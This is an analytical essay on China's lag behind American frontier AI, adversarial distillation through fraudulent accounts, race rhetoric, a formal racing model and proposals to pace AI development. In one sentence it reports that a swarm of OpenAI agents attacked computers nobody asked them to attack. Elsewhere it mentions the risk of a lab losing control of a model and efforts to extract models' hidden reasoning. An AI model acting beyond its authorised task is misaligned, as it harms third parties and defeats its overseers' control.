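Growth of about thirteenfold a year is the rate that reconciles two figures from 80,000 Hours, a 16-fold American advantage in compute and a 13-month lag from compute alone. Counting all the compute that Chinese companies can use lowers the American advantage to fivefold. The same growth rate then predicts a lag of 7.5 months, which is close to the observed lag.

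National compute totals are a crude measure of the compute behind a single training run. Companies use most of their chips for other things, such as serving customers and running experiments, and a country's chips are spread over many companies. AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, gives these reasons in *Why America Wins* for expecting a lag of only three to six months despite a fivefold difference in compute.

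Even the amount of compute used in the final training run is a poor guide to a model's quality. Epoch estimates that xAI's Grok 4 took about seven and a half times as much compute as GPT-5, though its figures for both models are speculative. Grok 4 scored lower. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, from November 2025, took about a fifth as much compute as GPT-4 had in 2023 and scored 19 points higher.

### What may fill the difference

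Better methods probably matter most. DeepSeek developed its own efficient designs, and Chinese laboratories publish their methods, so they learn from one another as well as from abroad. American laboratories publish less, but competitors can learn from even a secret breakthrough that something is possible. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* compares this to the first four-minute mile. A small academic team nearly reproduced DeepMind's protein-folding program AlphaFold 2 within seven months, and several laboratories built their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, some with several times less compute. Epoch doubts that such imitation can close the gap completely.

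Rented chips explain part of the surprise for anyone who counts only the chips inside China. The fivefold ratio already includes rented chips, so they cannot explain the gap that remains.

Concentration may help too. A laboratory with one main model can give it a larger share of its chips and people than Google can, because Google has many products. It can also concentrate on fewer skills. According to Interconnects, GLM-5.3 is probably narrower than the best American models. A model strong in programming will look closer to the frontier on tests full of programming tasks, which makes the lag appear shorter than it is.

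### Distillation

The most disputed explanation is distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, points out that this is often legitimate. Companies distil their own large models into cheaper ones, OpenAI has offered customers tools for distillation, and the Allen Institute for AI used it for its open Olmo 3 model. The complaint against Chinese laboratories is about what CNAS calls adversarial distillation, which takes another company's capabilities without permission.

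In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of obtaining over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. OpenAI and Google published evidence of similar campaigns at about the same time, according to Wildeford and Bearman's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*. Anthropic has since said that Alibaba alone exchanged more than 151 million messages with Claude in three months. The House committees report that Chinese developers disguised their access through networks of intermediaries. In September the American security agencies made similar accusations against six companies.

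At an assumed 2,000 tokens each, sixteen million exchanges come to 32 billion tokens, well under 1% of the trillions that laboratories use in pre-training. They could be far more useful than their volume suggests as worked solutions for post-training, where good material is scarce, but how much more is unclear.

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that distillation closes roughly half the gap, which 80,000 Hours compares to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. That comparison works if the United States has 16 times as much compute, because two fourfold increases would then close the whole gap. If the ratio is nearer to five or seven and Chinese methods are good, compute alone predicts a lag of 7.5 to 9 months, and distillation could account for at most two or three months. The estimate of "half" depends heavily on the compute ratio, and the earlier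 evidence favours the lower ratios.

Beren (2026), in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*, also thinks people have oversold distillation. He accepts that training on a stronger model's answers is an efficient way to start teaching a new model to reason, but denies that these answers are the main source of Chinese progress or that losing them would slow it much. Anthropic argues that Chinese laboratories have stayed close only because of their talent, loopholes in the export controls and distillation. The list starts with talent but doesn't show how much each factor contributed.

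Chinese laboratories have denied the accusations, according to Ahmed. A memo from Fudan University in Shanghai (2026) notes that Anthropic used the same announcement to justify restrictions on chips for China. Graylin, who does not speak for the laboratories, says that most or all laboratories distil one another's models. Chinese copying of closed American models is easy to see, he says, but nobody can watch what an American company does with a Chinese model it has downloaded. Meta, for example, reportedly used Qwen in training. He adds that researchers in China now publish more than 40% of the world's AI papers, which makes it hard to attribute most of their progress to theft.

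Papers do not settle the matter, since a laboratory can publish original research and also copy. Americans also distill open models, but the developers of those models usually permit it, so the practice does not excuse fraudulent accounts. Graylin is right, though, that a count of messages is evidence of copying but does not show how much the copying helped. Anthropic can see what an account asked but not whether the answers went into training. Only the Chinese laboratories know that, and they have no reason to disclose it. American companies have an interest in a high estimate of how much copying helped, because it supports the case for chip controls and for protection from cheaper competitors.

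A sudden loss of access to American models would be the best test of how much distillation helps. If distillation closes half the gap, the lag should grow by several months as American companies shut out fraudulent accounts, but if Beren is right, it should barely change. Chinese laboratories are also under pressure from American export controls, as Ahmed points out, so if the lag reaches nine months in 2027, it will be hard to tell whether the controls or the loss of access caused it.

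## How belief in a race affects governments and companies

American officials and companies began to describe AI as a race with China in 2017, years before anyone could measure how far Chinese language models lagged behind American ones. They have since changed their minds several times about what the winner would get.

### How the idea took hold in Washington

The State Council's AI plan of July 2017 alarmed American defence companies and think tanks. The defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS published a sponsored article in *The Atlantic* describing the United States as "at the precipice of another defining moment in history", at least as consequential as the space race. In the same year, according to a *New Yorker* report that Transformer cites, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company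 needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch".

In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress created and Eric Schmidt chaired, responded to worry about an AI race with China by recommending five times as much Pentagon spending on AI, closer ties between the military and AI companies, and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. The Pentagon's budget requests for AI only a little more than doubled between 2021 and 2024, from about $800 million to $1.8 billion. The Biden administration followed the advice on controls more closely in the rules it issued in October 2022. Jason Matheny, who had worked at the commission, was one of the people behind those rules.

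Until ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, concern about an AI race was mostly about weapons and economic strength. Several senior Biden officials then began to worry about being second to AGI. They had come to believe that AGI was close, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever had it first would dominate for good. In late 2024 the U.S.-China Commission recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire it (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). In a March 2025 paper, Eric Schmidt, Alexandr Wang of Scale AI and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety opposed such a project, warning that it could provoke Chinese retaliation, perhaps a cyberattack (Slashdot, *Eric Schmidt Argues Against a 'Manhattan Project for AGI'*).

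The Trump administration still described AI as a race but changed what winning meant. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled *Winning the Race*, opens by saying that the United States is racing for "global dominance" in AI. The plan calls for fewer regulations, faster construction of data centres, pressure on states not to write their own AI rules, and more government purchases of AI. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction. For David Sacks, winning meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack". An official who warned of losing the race might have meant weapons in 2021, AGI in 2024 and sales in 2025, and a policy that helps with one of these can hurt another. Restricting chip exports makes sense if the goal is to build AGI first, but it works against gaining market share because it reduces sales.

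### What companies gain from it

Companies have cited the race when asking for many things. The day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Wang, whose company sells services to the Pentagon, bought a full-page ad in *The Washington Post* telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the Action Plan, including in a request for looser copyright rules on training data. In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website against SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests of powerful models. The site warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The firm and OpenAI's Greg Brockman later launched a political fund, Leading the Future, which raised over $100 million for candidates who support the industry.

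According to AI Now Institute's *US-China AI Race*, companies and national security officials have both used the race to argue against antitrust and privacy rules. The institute's later *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the race a "critical asset" that wins American companies support from their own government and potentially from others. Politicians in both parties also describe AI as a race. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, Republican Ted Cruz said that America had to beat China, and Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China". At the same hearing, OpenAI's Sam Altman asked for regulation "that does not slow us down" (*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025)).

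The evidence that the race argument has changed policy is mixed, though Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything" and get it done. California's governor vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047, but his main stated objection was that it judged models by their size and cost instead of by how people used them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ban on state AI laws, although the ban's supporters had argued that a patchwork of state rules would help China. Trump then tried to limit state AI laws by executive order.

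Companies also disagree about how America should compete. Anthropic cites China as a reason for stricter chip controls, while Nvidia argues that America wins by selling its technology everywhere. Each position suits the company that holds it, but both could still be sincere. Anthropic, for example, gave up revenue when it stopped serving Chinese users.

### The argument that the race began as a fiction

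Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, has long criticised talk of an AI race. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2017) warned that the rhetoric alone could lead developers to neglect safety and raise the risk of conflict. In his later paper *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, he criticises the strong version of the race story, in which China is sprinting towards AGI and the first country to reach it gains a lasting advantage. He thinks Americans, especially technology companies, promoted this story without good evidence of a Chinese sprint, and that it could become self-fulfilling.

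Ó hÉigeartaigh and the researcher Kristy Loke made the case for a wider audience in *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*. They write that most of Beijing's influential advisers doubt that AGI is imminent, and that China's leaders have not made AGI a national target. They argue that these leaders want AI to help move the economy away from low-cost exports. They acknowledge that a race to AGI exists, but they believe that American companies are running it against one another and using "the spectre of Chinese AGI" to justify it.

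The second half of the claim is easy to support. In the Brookings podcast, Chan said that American laboratories are spending enormous sums on compute because they are racing to be first, and he cited estimates of a trillion dollars or more for American data centres and computing infrastructure in 2027. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would have reason to race one another even if China had no AI industry.

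The first half predates the Five-Year Plan's phrase about exploring paths to general AI, but it still describes the government fairly well, though not DeepSeek or Alibaba. "Fiction" is too strong a word for the wider rivalry, and Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke don't deny that this rivalry exists.

### Why intentions may not settle it

People who still want the United States to race can accept all this and reply that intentions change faster than capabilities. Chinese laboratories are six or seven months behind, some of their founders want AGI, and the government could decide next year that it does too. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, which assesses how states might respond to artificial superintelligence (ASI), makes a similar point from China's side. If the United States had superintelligence and no other country was close, Beijing might expect to lose its standing as a great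 power, or the Party its hold on the country. The size of the gap would matter more than who got there first. By this reasoning, each government has reason to fear the other's capabilities even if both have peaceful plans.

Ó hÉigeartaigh accepts part of this. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes him as finding it "plausible" that AI will one day let a leader extend its lead indefinitely. He disputes the claim that China is already racing for such a lead. The reply also holds only if the winner stays in control of its own AI. The paper finds that believers in permanent dominance and those who fear human extinction expect much the same technology, and differ mainly over whether anyone could control it.

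The more modest case for rivalry rests on economic and military strength and does not depend on AGI. In *Winning the Defining Contest*, Williams (2025) calls predictions of AGI's arrival speculative, but still sees AI as the central contest of the century and expects it to last for decades. He wants the United States to adopt AI faster and avoid regulation based on exaggerated risks.

The strongest objection to racing is that it may cause the rival to race. If China will race whatever America does, the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither raced. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject that premise in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) and argue that racing makes rivals more likely to race. If they are right, both restraint and racing can be stable, and the outcome depends on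 what each side expects of the other. The case for racing then depends heavily on whether Beijing would start a sprint unprompted, and its present behaviour is some evidence that it would not.

### A model of racing teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, uses a formal model to show how competition can make racers careless, whoever they are. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Precautions take time, so a team's score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

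Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At an enmity of 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues then look for the equilibrium, the choices from which no team can gain by departing alone. If no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included, every team chooses

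*s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*)

or full safety if the result is above 1.

If two teams with *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1 both start with full safety, each wins half the time and always succeeds when it wins, so each has an expected value of 0.5. If one team cuts its safety to 0.9, it wins 59.5% of the time and succeeds in 90% of those cases, which raises its expected value to 0.536. The other team has the same incentive to cut, and both continue until they reach the formula's 0.5. Each then has an expected value of 0.25, and a team that cut further to 0.4 would lower its own to 0.238. Each team still wins half the time, but the chance of disaster has risen from zero to 50%.

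The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster when *μ* = 1:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In this model, more teams and more enmity both raise the risk. More surprisingly, knowledge of capabilities also raises it, because a team that knows it is weak takes chances it would otherwise avoid. When everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead over the second team divided by the enmity, so a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1 give a safety level of 0.2. Extra teams can instead lower the risk if *μ* is high, meaning that skill matters far more than cutting corners, and each team knows only its own capability, because the winner is then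 likely to be a strong team that sees no need for risks.

### Which assumptions fit two states

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the model assumes a disaster harms everyone, since every team gets a payoff of 0. This assumption fits the United States and China fairly well, because an AI that nobody could control would probably not stop at a border. In the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the advantage of moving first leads players to race however large the shared catastrophe would be. The likely intuition is that holding back protects nobody if the rival goes ahead anyway.

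The model's assumption of a single race that ends when the first team finishes fits less well. A writer for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, expects Chinese laboratories to follow closely behind any American superintelligence, and sees no race with "a clear end point". The model also assumes that both teams want the same prize equally. If Beijing mainly wants AI in its factories, an American AGI that it could copy or buy might do it little harm, and its enmity in the model's sense would be low. Enmity would be high if Beijing expected to lose power permanently. In the model, the same American project could therefore be nearly harmless or very dangerous, depending on what Chinese leaders think it is for.

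The assumption that all teams draw their capability from the same range is also doubtful for two countries with such unequal supplies of chips. By the model's logic, a leader six months ahead could take more precautions than one with a rival close behind, but an American laboratory's closest rival is usually another American laboratory. In the table, five companies with moderate enmity face at least as much risk as two bitterly opposed states. The percentages depend on an arbitrary choice of *μ* and are not forecasts, but the comparison supports Ó hÉigeartaigh's view that the race among American companies deserves more attention.

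The formula also implies that a mistaken belief could be dangerous, though Armstrong and colleagues don't discuss this case. A team with no rivals would choose full safety. If it wrongly believed it had one hostile rival, it would choose a safety level of 0.5 and run a 50% risk of disaster.

### How people in China describe the contest

Xi Jinping stresses competition when he addresses domestic audiences and cooperation when he addresses international ones. In a June 2024 speech on science and technology, he told scientists to feel a "new sense of urgency" and to fight on "the front line and main battlefield of international competition". Williams presents the phrase as Xi describing the struggle over AI, but the passages he quotes concern China's weakness in original innovation generally. They are good evidence that Xi sees a technological rivalry, but contain little about AGI. At the Shanghai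 conference in July 2026, Xi urged the world to collaborate without rivalries (Mbachu (2026), in *US-China AI rivalry becomes a battle to export competing tech governance visions*). Premier Li Qiang called for "global solidarity" at the same event a year earlier.

China's actions look more competitive than these speeches. Mbachu describes an institute in Suzhou that teaches the Chinese approach to AI to trainees from Indonesia and Laos, and an American-sponsored centre in Burkina Faso that teaches the American approach.

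In *People's Daily*, the National Development and Reform Commission, China's top economic planning body, compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that the race framing "crowds out room for more meaningful policy". Laboratory heads are more concerned about supplies. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

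### Fear, controls and self-sufficiency

Chinese leaders can regard AI as a tool for growth and still treat American policy as a threat. In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to make itself safer make another feel less safe, so it responds in kind. Rendall and colleagues think AI is especially prone to this because nobody can count it as they count missiles. With chips, American fear leads to export controls, the controls push China towards self-sufficiency, and Chinese self-sufficiency increases American fear. Rhodium Group calls this a "snowball effect" in *The Real Stakes of the AI Race*, and expects a cornered China to look for leverage elsewhere, possibly in the Taiwan Strait.

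There is good evidence that fear helped produce the controls. The 2021 commission asked for them. In *A Costly Illusion of Control*, published in The Cairo Review, Paul Triolo traces the current controls partly to "compute governance", broadly the idea that whoever controls chips can control AI. But fear of losing a race to AGI only partly explains the controls. The October 2022 rules came out a month before ChatGPT, and officials justified them by citing China's military and its human rights abuses.

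The controls strengthened China's wish for its own chips. Chan said on the Brookings podcast that they give Chinese policymakers a strong incentive to build a complete domestic supply chain. Phenomenal World (2025), a political economy publication, judged the restrictions at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it. Distrust adds to this incentive. In the summer of 2025, Beijing summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in a chip designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied the allegation, but a commentary from UTS (2025), a university in Sydney, predicted that China would push harder for self-sufficiency whether or not it was true. But Beijing's reluctance over the H200 suggests that the controls sped up an existing policy.

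The last link, from Chinese self-sufficiency back to American fear, is the weakest. DeepSeek's R1 did frighten Americans. Sacks said it showed that the race was "very competitive" and that Trump had been right to cancel Biden's executive order on AI. But DeepSeek had trained the model on Nvidia chips, so Americans were alarmed by a good Chinese model rather than by Chinese independence. Huawei's small chip output should, if anything, have reassured them.

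American officials also disagree about how to respond to China's progress. Sacks concluded that the United States should sell China more chips so that Chinese AI would run on American hardware, and in January 2026 Washington approved sales of the H200. In November it tightened the rules on renting chips. Commercial interests and changes of personnel have more than once interrupted this feedback loop, which would otherwise have produced steadily tighter controls.

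American race talk may also affect the politics of AI safety in China. Samm Sacks was at the 2025 Shanghai conference when the US Action Plan came out, and heard a Chinese participant say that its opening line made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. The remark fits a warning from a group of British experts, reported in Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, that the race framing can become self-fulfilling whether or not it is accurate. This is only one person's account of one meeting, but it describes pressure inside China that outsiders seldom see, and the complaint was about Washington's rhetoric rather than its export controls.

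## What China's lag means for slowing or speeding up frontier AI

A slowdown could give American companies time to make their models safer, but it could also let Chinese companies catch up. How soon they caught up would depend on China's lag, which is about six or seven months, and on whether Chinese progress slowed as well, which is much harder to measure.

### Amodei's limit

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) makes the best-known case for pacing, which means deliberately slowing frontier AI to allow time for safety work. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote the essay in September because two things had changed his mind. AI had begun to speed up the development of the next generation of AI, and over the summer a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computers that nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed independent evaluators inside every frontier company, then limits agreed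 among companies in democratic countries, and finally coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible. Companies would keep training models under his proposal. He thinks "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities would greatly reduce the risk of disaster, if researchers spent the time making AI do what people intend.

In passages that Qian quotes, Amodei writes that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as their lead over authoritarian countries. If they slow by more, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party "will pull ahead". He therefore wants to keep the lead "as large as possible" through chip controls, action against distillation and tighter security. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* objects that he is asking the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. The United States could do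 both if the controls slow China more than the slowdown slows America, but the controls make it much harder to get Beijing's agreement.

A bigger problem is that the American lead, by Amodei's own estimate, is too short for the delay of up to two years he had hoped for. In a second essay, published on 30 November, he put the lead over Chinese models at rarely more than six to 12 months, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). By his own rule, that allows a delay of a year at most. His plan works only if the lead grows or China slows down too.

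Amodei also writes in the second essay that Anthropic has delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company now keeps any new model that advances the frontier out of research on future models for 14 days, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days. He still rejects a full pause as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first (Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026)).

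Critics have attacked this position from opposite sides. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sides with President Trump, who said that "whoever wins AI wins". Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that America can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks how a small advantage on a frontier model would turn into military domination, and why anyone should assume the United States could control an AI powerful enough to make factories, energy and alliances irrelevant. Amodei can't easily dismiss the last question, because he has himself warned about losing control of AI.

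### Qian's reply

In December Qian replied that no American lead will ever seem large enough. On a trip to Washington, several people had told her that the United States should get further ahead so that it could be more comfortable with pacing. She asked them how far would be enough, and none had a clear answer. She concluded from the policies they favoured that the answer was "the larger, the better".

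She thinks the lack of an answer comes from what she calls the "but China" bundle, six popular beliefs that people use to argue against regulation in the United States. Three are about AI's inputs (talent, electricity and data) and three about its outputs (sales, the use of open models and diffusion). She thinks neither talent nor electricity would change frontier progress much during a slowdown, because researchers would not move to China quickly enough and extra power would not give Chinese laboratories the chips they lack. Industry also uses almost two thirds of China's electricity. She argues that people reach the opposite view by confusing official ambitions with achievements, resources with capabilities, and single examples with the whole country. She calls the problem psychological and expects "get ahead first" to become a permanent argument against any limit on speed.

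The evidence on electricity, data and researchers in China largely supports Qian. Her psychological explanation is harder to test, and there are other possible explanations. Companies that want fewer rules benefit when nobody defines the target. A larger lead would also give more time and protect against errors in estimates of the lead, which range from two to 14 months. It is therefore reasonable to want a larger lead if you can say how long a delay you want and how much of the lead you would give up for it. Qian's complaint is strongest against people who haven't worked that out.

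### How much delay a lead could buy

The calculation below is an illustration, not a forecast. Suppose a slowdown makes American models arrive *D* months later than they otherwise would, and that a share *d* of Chinese progress depends on following the American frontier. Chinese models then arrive *d* × *D* months late as well. If the lead was *L* months to begin with, what remains of it is

*L* − (1 − *d*) × *D*

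The lead is gone when this reaches zero, which happens at

*D* = *L* / (1 − *d*)

The table gives the result in months for leads of four, 6.5 and nine months. Four months is the shortest gap Epoch AI has measured since 2023, and 6.5 is a typical estimate. Nine is Epoch's average of seven months plus two that ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds because American companies often hold back their best models for months.

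| Share of Chinese progress that depends on following | Lead of 4 months | Lead of 6.5 months | Lead of 9 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 6.5 | 9 |
| 0.25 | 5.3 | 8.7 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 13 | 18 |
| 0.75 | 16 | 26 | 36 |

With a lead of 6.5 months, Amodei's extra year needs a *d* of about 0.46, and his extra two years need about 0.73.

A slowdown delays AI models by less time than it lasts. If American companies worked at half speed and *d* were 0.5, Chinese companies would work at three quarters of their normal speed and catch up after 26 months. By then, American models would be 13 months behind where they would have been without the slowdown.

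The table also assumes that the whole lead is used up, which nobody recommends. Someone who wanted a year's delay, thought *d* was 0.5 and wanted to finish at least three months ahead would need to start with a nine-month lead (12 × 0.5 + 3). That is one possible answer to Qian's question.

The formula relies on two generous assumptions, that all American frontier companies slow down together and that each side's speed stays constant. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, so a delay at Anthropic alone may not slow the American frontier at all. If a Chinese laboratory found a way to have AI improve itself and doubled its pace while the Americans stood still, it could close a 6.5-month gap in a little over three months.

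An American slowdown might not affect Chinese laboratories immediately. A laboratory that learns from American models released six months ago still has six months of newer models to learn from, so it might catch up during an American pause and only then have nothing left to follow. If American companies slowed to half speed instead of stopping, a laboratory that only follows would stay 6.5 months behind on the calendar. The Americans would make only half as much progress in that time, so their lead would shrink to about three months of normal progress and stay there.

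### What share of Chinese progress depends on following

ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind the United States, instead of six or seven, if it could not follow it. The article calls this "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind someone else. Drafting includes distillation, buying training data and practice environments months later at a fraction of the price, reading about techniques that American laboratories have already proved, and theft. The estimate relies mostly on the Institute for Progress's calculation that distillation closes about half of a 13-month gap.

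The figures of 6.5 and 13 months are sizes of a gap, while *d* is a share of speed, so they don't directly show that half of Chinese progress depends on following, or that *d* is 0.5. They are linked because Chinese laboratories that had copied everything available would have to rely on their own chips and ideas, which would take them past a frozen American frontier about 13 months after it froze. The formula also gives 13 months when *d* is 0.5. Thirteen months is therefore better understood as the time until China could overtake a frontier that had stopped moving, though it might draw level sooner.

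Other estimates give a similar or smaller share. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* quotes Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft, who thinks the gap could almost double without distillation. That would put *d* just under 0.5. But the article puts the current gap at three to six months, so even without distillation it would be less than a year.

The Institute for Progress assumed a sixteenfold American advantage in compute, which is probably too high. With an advantage of five to seven times, compute alone would put China 7.5 to 14.5 months behind, and *d* would be between about 0.13 and 0.55, depending on where Chinese methods come from. A slowdown would deprive Chinese laboratories of new methods if they had been learning them from Americans, but not if they had been inventing their own.

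There is evidence that Chinese laboratories both innovate and imitate. Chan credits them with genuine innovations. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* finds that they lead the world in research on efficient models, but use most of it to build products that resemble American ones and appear four to six months later. According to one of its sources, DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars today if ChatGPT had not led Liang Wenfeng to bet on language models. Epoch AI says that ideas also spread between laboratories through gossip and staff who change jobs. ChinaTalk notes that ideas spread this way in both directions, and that laboratories with more compute can run more experiments and so probably make more of the discoveries.

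ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff in July that the company would stop distilling other companies' models. He acknowledged that ByteDance was falling behind as a result, Hindustan Times reports, but the company has other income and can afford to offer weaker models for a while. His admission is good evidence that distillation helps, since he had no reason to exaggerate its benefit, but he gave no figure for how much.

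Anthropic says new safeguards have cut the data that distillers collect from its models by 90% to 99%, at a possible cost of 5% to 7% of its revenue. OpenAI says its testers now recover a model's hidden reasoning less than 1% of the time, down from 54%. Both companies are reporting on their own defences, and Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around them. Programming is particularly hard to protect, because a customer who uses Claude to write software has to see the files it changes and the tests it runs. It is also where Chinese models seem to have copied most and are closest to American ones.

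I think *d* is probably somewhat below 0.5, which puts the available delay at eight to 12 months. A year is the optimistic case, and two years would be possible only if the lead grows. Anthropic has claimed that closing the loopholes in chip controls and stopping distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, which would be enough for a two-year delay, but the company benefits from both policies.

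Chip controls could add to the available delay because they slow what Chinese laboratories can do on their own, whereas ending distillation would only make the delay more certain. If American companies stopped Chinese laboratories from copying their models, the lead would grow and *d*, the share of Chinese progress that depends on following, would shrink. In the simplest case, the lead would rise from 6.5 months to 13 and *d* would fall from 0.5 to zero, so the available delay would stay at 13 months. That figure would be more certain because people can measure a lead but have to guess at *d*.

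### A rival, a follower or neither

Those who see China purely as a rival would set *d* at zero. They expect Chinese labs to keep working at full speed, so China would catch up after six or seven months of American restraint. Pacing would then require either Beijing's agreement or much tighter chip controls.

If China is mostly a follower, the United States has more room to slow frontier AI development. Hindustan Times compares China to a water-skier, who may at times go faster than the boat but never overtakes it. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could probably regulate on its own and stay ahead, partly because each step in capability takes several times as much compute as the last. If training compute grows fivefold a year, an American company that gave up half of its own would be set back only about five months.

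To the extent that China's progress follows America's, racing to stay ahead also speeds up China. If *d* is 0.5, six months of extra American progress bring China forward by three months, so the lead grows by only three months.

But Chinese laboratories don't want to remain followers. LatePost, a Chinese technology publication, paraphrased Zhang as saying that distillation would let ByteDance keep closing the gap but make it "difficult to truly surpass" the leaders. Liang Wenfeng warned in 2024 that China would "forever be a follower" if it did not close the gap between imitation and originality. An American slowdown would give their companies a strong reason to put more money into original research. *d* could therefore fall during a long slowdown, and the second year of delay would then shrink the lead by more than the first.

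If Beijing mainly wants to spread AI through its economy, it may not try to use the time an American slowdown would give it. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argued in November 2025 that China accepts a lag of one or two years in models and expects to win on applications. The lag has been shorter than that, but the description fits AI Plus well. According to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents found that Beijing encourages distillation partly to make AI cheaper for manufacturers. A factory in Suzhou that wants a small model to inspect parts does not need China to win a race to AGI, and an American slowdown would not stop it from installing one.

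The reading that China's government is indifferent to AGI is the most reassuring one for supporters of pacing, but it covers only the government. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai have founders or chief executives who talk openly about AGI, and they would decide how their laboratories used an American pause. The shortage of chips limits these companies more reliably than the government's indifference does.

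### Dangerous capabilities that arrive later

Even if China never catches up, its labs will reach today's American capabilities within months. 80,000 Hours advises people who worry about the most powerful American model to expect an equally capable Chinese model about six months later. The delay may be as short as four months for hacking capabilities. Nobody can withdraw a model once its weights are public.

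Defenders can repair their software in the months between American companies reaching a dangerous capability and Chinese laboratories reaching it, and pacing changes how long that gap is. Suppose the lead is 6.5 months and American companies reach the capability six months later than planned. If Chinese laboratories do not slow at all, they reach it two weeks after the Americans. If they slow by half as much as the Americans (*d* = 0.5), the gap is three and a half months. In the first case the capability appears in China when it would have anyway, and in the second it appears three months later. But in both cases, defenders who depend on the American model to find the flaws first would have less time to use it.

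Companies could avoid this by continuing to build models but releasing them to the public later, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Defenders could get early access while Chinese laboratories would have nothing new to copy. ChinaTalk expects such delays to preserve the true American lead and perhaps widen it. But they would not slow the growth of capabilities, so they would not reduce the risk that worries Amodei most, that a company loses control of a model inside its own laboratory.

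Beijing could also stop a dangerous model before release. ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi*, a podcast recorded after Moonshot released Kimi K3, discusses whether the government has any way to do this, and considers futures ranging from letting companies publish what they like to full nationalisation. China's registration rules test what a chatbot tells the public about politics and were not designed to check whether it can hack into a power company.

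### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Neither government has accepted a slowdown. Trump said the United States was ahead of China and must not lose that lead (Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*). He also called fear of AI a "hoax". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said "nothing else would matter" if China took the lead.

Beijing has stated its refusal mostly through state media. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Xi Jinping himself called Amodei's proposal a "Cold War playbook", but the report is second-hand and the phrase sounds more like a spokesman's. *Global Times* described the proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies" and to exclude China from global rule-making. The accusation is unfair to Amodei's concern about safety, but he did ask for wider chip controls in the same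 essay. It is hard to see why a government would accept a plan that aims to keep it as far behind as possible.

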